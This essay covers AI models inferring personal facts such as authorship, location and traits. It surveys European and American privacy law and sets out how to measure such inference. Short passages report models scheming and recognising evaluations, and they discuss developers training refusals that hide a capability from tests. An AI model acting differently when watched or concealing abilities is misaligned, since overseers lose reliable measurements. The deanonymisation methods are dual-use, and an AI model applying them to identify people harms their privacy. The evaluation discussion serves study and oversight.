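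A promise that research data are "de-identified" refers to what an organisation removes before sharing them. Anthropic removed some details from its interviews with scientists, but AI agents still identified several of the scientists from their research. Promises of anonymity can also fail without any AI. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees only how many members of a team chose each answer in a survey about the company's culture. If everyone took part and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member of the team is critical.

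In blind review, the organisers promise not to tell authors who reviewed their paper. Authors may still find out even if the organisers keep that promise, since Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews from the text alone. A conference could forbid authors to try this, but it would struggle to catch an author who asks a chatbot privately.

"The model has no access to your location" usually means that the app doesn't send the model the device's coordinates. The model may still receive clues to your location, such as a time zone, a photo of a street or a complaint about a hook turn. Privacy International warns that social media platforms and other companies might make money from locations they infer, which a promise about GPS data would not prevent.

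### Inferred facts in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. According to the European Data Protection Board, information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect on them. An inference about a particular person is therefore personal data. "Connor likes green" is personal data even if someone merely guessed it from the general statement "Green is a popular colour", which is not personal data. If a company records a guess that a user is pregnant, it holds personal data about that user even if the guess is wrong.

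According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Suppose many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both. The description "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" identifies that person.

Whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. A method doesn't count if its chance of success is insignificant in practice because it is impossible, is illegal, or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Organisations must consider current technology and developments they can reasonably foresee.

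The EDPB warns organisations not to assume that nobody has a motive to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. Ko and colleagues' agents, for example, linked records to people while answering ordinary business questions. The EDPB says that a contract forbidding re-identification is not the same as a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore it. Even a legal ban counts for less if there is evidence that people are likely to break it.

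The answer can differ between two organisations that hold the same data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information linking them to their authors. Some authors complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

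The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case (*EDPS v SRB*) in September 2025. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. But pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The SRB still had to inform people about the recipients of their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could itself identify who wrote them.

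Under the ruling, an organisation benefits from withholding the key to a pseudonymised dataset, but the key matters less if the text identifies its author without it. A recipient of free-text comments now has to consider both whether the recipient can get the key and what a language model could infer from the comments' style and content.

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation, and these rules can cover facts that are only inferred. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the stricter rules applied because publishing the name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, it held that a customer's order is health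 data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else.

Language models make this principle hard to apply. If data are sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from them, almost any long chat history is sensitive. It would be easier to apply the stricter rules only when a company draws or uses such an inference, but in the Lithuanian case the Court looked at what the published name could reveal, whatever the publisher intended.

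The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities. A company needs a legal basis to identify people from their posts, but the law may not cover a person who privately asks a chatbot to identify the owner of an anonymous account, although it still covers the chatbot's provider.

### How an anonymous dataset can become personal

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but the EDPB considers the data personal again if the chance of identifying someone rises until it is no longer insignificant. The EDPB recommends regular reassessment and expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification.

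Suppose a university published 1,000 interviews without names in 2022, and 40 of them contain enough detail to identify the speaker. Nobody knows which 40, so finding them all means trying every interview. The figures below assume that an investigator needs five hours per interview at $50 an hour, and that an agent costs $2 per interview, within the range Lermen and colleagues reported for their own agent.

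| | Investigator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per interview | $250 | $2 |
| Cost of trying all 1,000 | $250,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per person identified | $6,250 | $50 |

At $6,250 per person, the university could argue that identification takes disproportionate effort. At $50, that argument is very weak.

An inexpensive search counts as identification only if it also gives usable answers. The EDPB does not count it as identification if someone infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation but is right about only one and cannot tell which. If an agent proposed 1,000 names for the interviews and 40 were right, with nothing to distinguish those 40, the data might still be anonymous. If it proposed only 45 names and 40 were right, the data would not be anonymous. An agent's ability to abstain when the evidence is weak can therefore change the legal status of a dataset.

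The 40 identifiable interviews affect whether the other 960 count as anonymous. Unless the organisation handles the identifiable records separately, the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it. The university would need a legal basis to keep publishing the full set. It would also have to stop calling the set "de-identified", a label the EDPB rejects for data about people who are still identifiable.

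The cost of searching the whole archive may always have been the wrong measure of anonymity. A colleague who suspects that a particular person gave one of the interviews might need only an afternoon to check. The EDPB recommends considering everyone who might receive the data, and for a public archive that includes people who know the speakers. In an earlier case about an EU press release, the Court took into account the research skills of investigative journalists because the release was intended for journalists. By that standard, some datasets were probably never as anonymous as their publishers believed.

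An organisation must also consider whether the data let people infer new facts about someone. To test this, the EDPB suggests producing the dataset twice, once with a person's records and once without them. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, a bank's old loan records might show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. Applying this pattern to a new customer doesn't make the old records personal data about that customer, although the prediction itself is personal data. Differential privacy quantifies how much including a person's records changes the result.

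### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the proposal would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Their main effect would be that one organisation's ability to identify a person does not by itself make the information personal data for another.

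Supporters of the change could point to *EDPS v SRB*, which also treats identifiability as depending on who holds the data. But the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, objected to it in February 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) quotes the Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

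The definition has not changed. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would keep it and add rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the EDPB would give technical and legal advice to help organisations apply pseudonymisation consistently. The Council would also let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, though people could object.

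Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can't begin until the European Parliament has a position. Rudl reports that the position was due in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the talks in Parliament have paused because its largest group, the EPP, is divided.

The Commission's wording would matter most when identification depends on something that only one organisation has, such as the key to a set of patient numbers. It would matter less when anyone with a web-searching agent can identify people from their chat logs or interviews. Even under the narrower definition, a company that could easily run such an agent would struggle to claim that it couldn't identify them.

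### American rules

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, intelligence or similar traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them or drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as how its algorithm works. A chatbot's guess may not be covered if it never enters a profile.

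Other states regulate particular kinds of inference. Washington's 2023 health privacy law covers health information that a company derives from other data, for instance with machine learning. Colorado's rules allow companies to make some sensitive inferences about adults without consent, but only if the purpose would be obvious to the consumer and the company deletes the inferences within 24 hours without sharing them.

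California also uses inference to define de-identified data. A business must not reasonably be able to use the data to infer information about a particular consumer. It must also publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and require the same of recipients by contract. California's definition therefore requires contracts, whereas the EDPB accepts them only as a supplement to technical measures.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading privacy promises. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that the agency had sent legal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands mainly concern safety incidents and safeguards,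 but a person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that they also cover marketing materials and documents on the companies' privacy policies.

The published reports don't indicate that the FTC is asking what models infer about users, or that it has found either company's privacy promises to be false. In principle, a promise can be literally true and still deceptive if it misleads a reasonable customer. "We don't collect your location" might be deceptive if the company routinely estimated the customer's location from photos and used that estimate to choose adverts.

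### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law focuses too much on the data that go into a decision and too little on the conclusions an organisation draws. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them in practice.

In 2014 the EU's highest court held that people applying for Dutch residence permits could see the personal data in their files, but that the officials' legal analysis was not itself personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments are personal data about the candidate, but that the right to correct data doesn't allow candidates to change their answers after the exam. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude, partly from these rulings, that data protection law gives people little help in challenging how someone has assessed them.

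Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and how accurate the data and methods are. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

Suppose a lender wants a model to infer money troubles from the style and timing of an applicant's messages. The lender would first have to explain why it is acceptable to judge borrowers by when they write. It would then have to show that the inference is relevant to repayment and publish evidence of how often it is right. The last requirement could be the hardest, because income is one of the traits that models infer least accurately, and some of their guesses rely on stereotypes.

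One objection is that nobody can say exactly what counts as an inference. A chatbot that replies in simpler words has in some sense estimated the user's age or education, and probes can detect such traits in a model's activations even when its replies never mention them. Requiring companies to justify every such inference would be unworkable. A regulator could reasonably limit the duty to inferences that a company records, discloses or uses in a decision, but this would miss cases where a model silently gives some users worse answers.

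Inferences are also often useful. People want a chatbot to realise that their symptoms are urgent or that "football" means soccer, and they would tire of approving each guess. This is a good argument against banning inference, but not against Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, which would allow any inference that an organisation can justify.

The law sometimes encourages companies to infer personal facts. Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites with pornography to have effective age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods that estimate age from a person's face or from where else they have used their email address. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long they have had an account. ChatGPT applies extra protections to users it classes as minors, and misclassified adults can prove their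 age, for example with a selfie.

Age estimation shows how protecting one interest can harm another. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its system detects 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult. Those adults would have to accept a restricted service or hand over more personal data to correct the mistake. A stricter threshold would flag fewer adults but miss more minors.

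A right to reasonable inferences wouldn't settle that trade-off, but it would require the company to publish the error rates, explain its choice of threshold and offer a way to appeal. It could also prevent the company from using the estimated age for advertising. The proposal would be hard to enforce, because a company would write its own justification and few users could check the accuracy figures.

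### What an honest promise could say

An organisation can seldom promise that a model won't be able to work something out, because that depends on the text, what the model already knows and what better models will be able to do. It can promise not to look for certain facts, record them, act on them or pass them on. The promises discussed above could be reworded like this:

| Usual promise | More honest wording |
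|---|---|
| Incognito chat | "We delete this chat after 30 days unless the law requires us to keep it. The model may still work out things you haven't told it." |
| We do not store your name | "Your messages may reveal who you are. We won't try to find out, and we won't use them to build a profile of you." |
| De-identified research data | "We removed names and tested the data against an AI agent with web search in December 2026. Future tools may identify more people." |
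| Blind review | "We won't tell the authors who you are, but they may be able to tell from your review." |
| No access to your location | "We don't give the model your GPS location. It may estimate where you are from your messages and photos. We won't store or sell that estimate." |

Promises like these are less comforting, but outsiders can check parts of them. An auditor can look for inferred traits in a company's databases and advertising categories, and a regulator can penalise the company if the auditor finds any. It is harder to check whether a trait has influenced the model's answers, because the influence leaves no database entry and may not show in the model's reasoning. A company that promises equal treatment would have to run tests like those of Zhong and colleagues.

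## Measuring how much a model infers

An organisation needs to know how often a model succeeds at inference before it can promise anything about what the model will infer, and one score is rarely enough to establish this. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments used by Desai and colleagues when it ran in Claude Code, but for only 1% through the API. A laboratory that published a score from only one of these routes could mislead its readers.

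Before seeing any results, an evaluator should write down which fact the model has to infer and which answers count as right. This removes the temptation to loosen the rules afterwards. Accepting variants such as abbreviated first names, for example, raised Fable 5.2's score on the ICML reviews by about five points.

### Knowing the right answer without exposing anyone

To score a guess, the evaluator has to know the answer, but finding out who owns a secret account would itself expose someone. Researchers have used four kinds of data to avoid this, each with its own bias:

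| Data | How the evaluator knows the answer | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Private texts | The authors or the record-holder supply it | Participants may publish more than most people |
| Accounts with links removed | The owner had linked the account to a named profile | The owner wasn't trying to hide |
| Split histories | Both halves come from one account | The halves are more alike than two separate accounts |
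| Synthetic profiles | The evaluator invented the person | The text may repeat a model's stereotypes |

Private texts need careful handling as well as permission. In their study of the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues sent the model companies the text of each review without names, email addresses or reviewer numbers, and checked the answers on their own computers. They used only services that had agreed not to train on the text or not to keep it. These precautions protect the reviewers and keep the reviews usable for testing later models.

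When a test uses linked accounts, the result depends on how much identifying information the evaluator removes. Lermen and colleagues deleted direct identifiers but left in the names of people the account owner knew. The evaluator needs to delete enough that the text no longer contains the answer, but not so much that the task becomes harder than a real attack.

Split histories avoid that problem, but researchers still have to choose which comments and users to include. In their before-and-after test, Lermen and colleagues discarded a year of comments between the two halves so that a model couldn't match them by a shared news story or a temporary worry. They also left out people who posted very little, and in the film test they kept only users who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. Leaving these people out makes matching look easier than it would be for a random pair of accounts.

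Synthetic profiles don't expose any real person's information, so anyone can repeat the test on the same data. They are useful for comparing models or defences, but weak evidence of how often a model would be right about real people.

None of these designs covers people who work hard to stay anonymous. An evaluator could recruit owners of real pseudonymous accounts who agree to let a model try to identify them, though the most cautious would probably refuse.

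The test should also include people who have no match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 such users. Without such cases, an evaluator can't tell how often the system names someone when no candidate is correct, and so can't estimate its precision in settings where most people have no match.

### Ruling out other explanations

A correct answer is evidence of inference only if the model couldn't have got it some other way. The simplest precaution against memorised answers is to use material newer than the model's release. Material newer than the company's stated training cutoff is not enough, because that date generally covers only the first stage of training, and later stages may include newer text. All of Desai and colleagues' public texts appeared after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, but 8% came out before GPT-6.1 Sol, 23% before Gemini 4 Argon and 28% before DeepSeek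 V4.1 Flash.

If a system uses reference data, the evaluator should also search that data for the test items. Jiang and colleagues found that 534 of the 4,536 test photos in YFCC4k, about 12%, were also in the reference set that researchers usually pair with it. Removing exact copies is not enough, because systems can recognise the photographer. The evaluator should also ensure that no photographer appears in both sets, and compare the result with that from a control set of the same size.

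When a classifier learns to guess traits from text, no author should appear in both the training and test data. Otherwise, it may learn to recognize individual authors instead of signs of the trait. But authorship attribution tests whether a model can recognize an author from their other writing, so separating authors would make that task impossible.

Baselines show how much of its score a model could get without inferring anything from the text. For traits, the evaluator should report the score from always guessing the most common value. For authorship, a topic-only baseline gives the model the subject of a text without its wording, and should use the same question as the main test. A third baseline asks the same question about an unrelated text. It would show whether Claude tends to answer "Kelsey Piper" whenever someone asks it to guess an author, as one reader suspected.

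Each test should run in a new session through the API, without memory, account details or revealing file names. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that the writer, Piper, used the API to exclude such information. An evaluator can also save the complete request and search it for the answer.

To find out which cue matters, the evaluator can remove one cue at a time and ask again. The loss in bits is

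log₂(probability of the right answer with the cue ÷ probability without it)

Removing one cue at a time fails when two cues point to the same fact. Suppose a post mentions a stottie and a Metro that runs to the coast, and a model gives Newcastle a probability of 90%. The probability falls to 85% without the stottie and to 80% without the Metro, so each cue seems to matter little, at 0.1 and 0.2 bits. But if removing both lowers the probability to 10%, that is a difference of 3.2 bits. Testing every combination of ten cues would take 1,024 versions of the text, so the evaluator should remove related cues in groups. The evaluator should also rerun the unedited text several times, because some answers change by chance.

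### Why the share of right answers misleads

Most studies report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first answer is right. As a hypothetical example, three models each name the right reviewer from a list of 3,672 people half the time. Each also gives a probability for its answer, and the remaining probability is assumed to be spread evenly over the other names.

| Model | Stated confidence | Top-1 accuracy | Recall at 90% precision | Average bits gained |
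|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every answer | 50% | 0% | 4.9 |
| B | 99% for every answer | 50% | 0% | 2.6 |
| C | 96% for half its answers, 4% for the rest | 50% | 48% | 5.7 |

Model C is the most dangerous because an attacker could accept only its confident answers and be right 96% of the time. With A or B, an attacker would have to treat every name as equally likely to be right or wrong.

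Recall at fixed precision captures this difference. The evaluator raises the confidence threshold until, say, 90% of the accepted answers are right, then reports the share of all findable people those answers identify. The choice of precision can change the conclusion. In Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was about the same with high reasoning effort (54.2%) as with low effort (55.0%). At 99% precision, high effort raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

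It also takes many answers to establish very high precision. If a system makes no mistakes in n answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of 99% precision therefore takes about 300 answers with no errors.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Fable 5.2 is underconfident. On the recent public texts, its stated confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. Underconfidence doesn't reduce recall at fixed precision, which uses confidence only to rank answers, but it misleads users who take the stated confidence literally.

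### Counting the bits gained

The last column of the table measures how far the text moved the model towards the truth:

bits gained = log₂(p ÷ prior)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer after reading the text, and the prior is the probability before reading it. If all 3,672 reviewers are equally likely at first, the prior is 1 ÷ 3,672, and identifying one with certainty would take log₂ 3,672 ≈ 11.8 bits. A model that puts 40% on the right reviewer has gained

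log₂(0.40 × 3,672) ≈ 10.5 bits

The model is still uncertain, but only about as uncertain as if it had to choose among two or three people instead of thousands.

A confident mistake gives a negative score, which is why model B scores so badly. If a model puts 99% on the wrong reviewer and spreads the other 1% over everyone else, its probability for the right reviewer falls to a hundredth of what it was before, a loss of 6.6 bits.

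The evaluator has to ask the model for probabilities in every case, score each one and average the scores. Using the model's accuracy as p gives the wrong answer. Model A is right half the time, and putting 50% into the formula gives 10.8 bits, but its true average is 4.9 because it loses one bit each time it is wrong. If the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, the evaluator can correct them before scoring, using a separate set of cases.

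The score also depends heavily on the prior. For example, a model might give a 40% probability to the one-kilometre circle where a photo was taken.

| Assumption before seeing the photo | Prior for that circle | Bits needed for certainty | Bits gained at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on land, all equally likely | 1 in 47 million | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| A popular spot where one photo in 10,000 is taken (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
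| Anywhere in Greater London, all equally likely | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 7.6 |

The model's answer is the same in every row. In the first row, the model gets credit for knowing that people rarely take holiday photos in the middle of Antarctica. The second row's prior is fairer for a set of tourist photos, and the third row's prior suits someone who already knows the photographer lives in London. An evaluator should choose the prior that matches what the attacker would know and report it with the score.

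When two models take the same test, the prior doesn't affect the comparison:

log₂(p₁ ÷ prior) − log₂(p₂ ÷ prior) = log₂(p₁ ÷ p₂)

If one model assigns the correct location twice the probability that another does, it has inferred one more bit, regardless of the prior assumed over locations. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than totals, which depend on the prior. They also remain meaningful when there is no list of candidates and nobody can say what the prior should be.

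Measuring inference in bits can't replace measuring recall at fixed precision, because models A and C differ by less than one bit, yet only C would let an attacker pick out people with confidence.

### Counting people instead of texts

Several texts by one person are not independent tests, since a model that recognises the writer once will probably do so again. Desai and colleagues' six contributors supplied 266 ordinary reviews, and two senior contributors wrote 174 of them. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 66% of those 174 and for 23% of the other four people's reviews, which is about 51% of all the reviews. If everyone in each group were equally recognisable, the average per person would be 37%.

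Error margins should also account for photos that come from the same photographer. Jiang and colleagues estimated theirs by drawing photographers at random 10,000 times, each time keeping all of each one's photos and recalculating the result. This gave PLONK's loss of 26.6 percentage points in country accuracy a margin of nearly four points either way. Drawing individual photos would have treated a prolific photographer's pictures as separate evidence and probably made the margin too small.

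An average can also hide which people are most at risk. Fable 5.2 identified the author's account for 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but for only 13% in a forum for anthropology questions.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model may score low only because the evaluator asked poor questions. Li and colleagues, who made EvalDetectBench, found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUROC. They therefore set aside a fifth of the transcripts for each model and tried every combination of up to five questions from their list of 20. The best of these 21,699 combinations will look good partly by luck. In a separate check, the researchers scored the chosen questions on transcripts they had not used to choose them. The chosen sets matched or beat the older fixed set once they included three or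 four questions.

The order of the steps in a prompt can also affect accuracy. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. Having the models list their observations before giving a verdict raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than ten points on texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas.

More reasoning can also reveal hidden ability. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 reported being at least slightly familiar with, its accuracy was 67.5% at low effort, 69.8% at the default setting and 80.2% at the maximum. An evaluator who tested only the low and default settings might have concluded that effort hardly mattered.

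Search tools and lists of candidates can raise the score further, but they change the task, so the evaluator should report the results with each separately. If the model gets a list, the report should also give the highest possible score. For example, Fable 5.2 scored 76% on the ICML reviews, where the maximum was 84% because only 84% of the reviews were by someone on the list.

Refusals can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose a model gets the same 500 comments in two settings. In the first it gives only 50 names, and 35 are right. In the second it gives 300, and 150 are right. Its accuracy on the comments for which it gave a name is 70% in the first setting and 50% in the second, which makes the setting with more refusals look like the greater threat. Its accuracy on all 500 comments is 7% and 30%, which shows how many people each setting would expose but counts a refusal as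 if the model didn't know the name. Publishing the numbers of right names, wrong names and refusals lets readers calculate both measures.

The evaluator should publish both the default result, which shows what ordinary users will encounter, and the strongest result, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The evaluator should select the strongest set-up on one group of people and measure it on another, because a set-up can score best on the first group by chance. Lermen and colleagues did something similar by building two separate Reddit datasets, one for developing their attack and one for the final test.

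### Inferring, mentioning and acting

As with recognising that it is being tested, a model may infer a fact only when asked, and it may infer the fact without mentioning it or acting on it, so these possibilities need separate tests.

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 conversations in which a user asks for dinner ideas and gives several hints of being pregnant without saying so. When asked directly, the model identifies the pregnancy in 80 of them. When it isn't asked, it mentions pregnancy in only 2, but it leaves out raw fish and other risky foods in 50, compared with 10 of 100 matching conversations without the hints.

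An evaluator who counted mentions would report 2%. Yet the hints changed the menu in about 40 more conversations than chance would explain, so the model must have used them without being asked. The direct question gives 80% for what the model can infer when prompted. The evaluator should ask that question in a separate session, because asking it first could make the model look for signs of pregnancy.

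Li and colleagues say that methods for measuring whether models think of a test unprompted are much less developed than methods for measuring whether they can recognise one when asked. The earlier results they review show why several measurements are needed. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Models without written reasoning mentioned tests in under 1% of cases, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of them.

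### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Recent cards focus much more on whether the model recognises tests than on what it can infer about people.

Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, and introduced more detailed ways to measure it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes scores of at least 6 on 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

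A score of 6 means the model's internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice it made. The 43% therefore combines recognising a test with acting on that recognition. A model that recognised every test but never acted on it would score low. As cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would behave worse, better or about the same in real use. Anthropic could address this by weakening the internal signal and reporting how the rate of misconduct changes.

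OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task is tested or graded, during both training and evaluation. It also covers a simulation based on the company's own coding traffic, and alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. No heading in its first nine sections mentions working out where a photo was taken, who wrote a text or who a user is, although the vision section could include a test of that kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the categories of dangerous ability that the company tracks, and does not include deanonymisation among them.

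Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judges that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than OpenAI and Google do in the cards it reviewed. Such disclosure matters for inference tests because outsiders can't check whether a supposedly unseen photo or essay was in the training data.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page notes that its scores are for the model with safeguards on unless it says otherwise, a practice that would also work well for inference scores. For inference, readers also need the score without safeguards. Anthropic already releases some models in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different levels of protection.

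Most public figures on how well AI systems identify authors and work out where photos were taken come from outside researchers. Before those figures existed, users had to rely on anecdotes. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* asked Anthropic to test these abilities and share the overall results, because half of the readers had confirmed that Claude could identify people by their style and the other half that it could not.

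### Whether publishing the scores helps attackers

Publishing overall scores seems to help potential victims more than attackers. The scores could save an attacker some work by showing which model to use and how much reasoning to request, but an attacker can also find this out by pasting in a few texts whose authors are known. Potential victims can't easily do the same, because they don't know which model someone will use against them or how to get the best results from it.

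Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, code and processed data because, they argued, releasing the code would make it trivial to attack people who really are anonymous. Desai and colleagues published their prompts but withheld the models' guesses and the private reviews, and they told Anthropic and OpenAI about the results before publication. This difference is reasonable because anyone can write a prompt asking who wrote a text, but building a working system to search thousands of accounts takes skill.

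Scores can also distort what developers do. If a company wants its model to score low on identifying anonymous writers, the easiest way is to train it to refuse prompts that resemble the test. That would protect people from casual users, but anyone who found another way to ask could still use the ability. Reporting the highest score evaluators can get from the model alongside its default score makes this harder to hide, especially if an outside evaluator keeps some of the prompts secret.

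### A minimum to publish

A developer could report each kind of inference in a short table. Here is what one for naming authors would contain, filled in for Fable 5.2 as far as Desai and colleagues' main results allow:

| Figure | Fable 5.2 naming authors |
|---|---|
| Texts, people and source of the answers | 15,136 private reviews by 3,342 people, from conference records |
| Default set-up | 55.5% right |
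| Strongest set-up tested | 76.1% with a list of names (84.1% possible) |
| Baseline without the author's wording | For Opus 5.5 on papers rather than reviews, 12% from five topic keywords |
| Recall at a stated precision | About 22% at 87% precision, on recent public texts |
| Calibration | 17% average confidence, 27% right, on recent public texts |
| Refusals | Under 2% through the API |
| Wrong names when no right answer is available | Not tested, since the prompt required a name |
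| Names authors without being asked | Not tested, since every prompt asked |

The two gaps at the bottom matter most to people who aren't targets. One affects strangers whom a model might wrongly name, and the other affects users who paste in text for editing and never wanted to know who wrote it. A developer could fill both gaps by running a few thousand extra queries.

To cover whether a model recognises tests, the same table would need to show how often the model misbehaves when its awareness of being tested is left alone and when it is suppressed. To cover personal traits, the table would need a separate row for each trait, because a high average can come mostly from traits that are easy to infer, such as sex.
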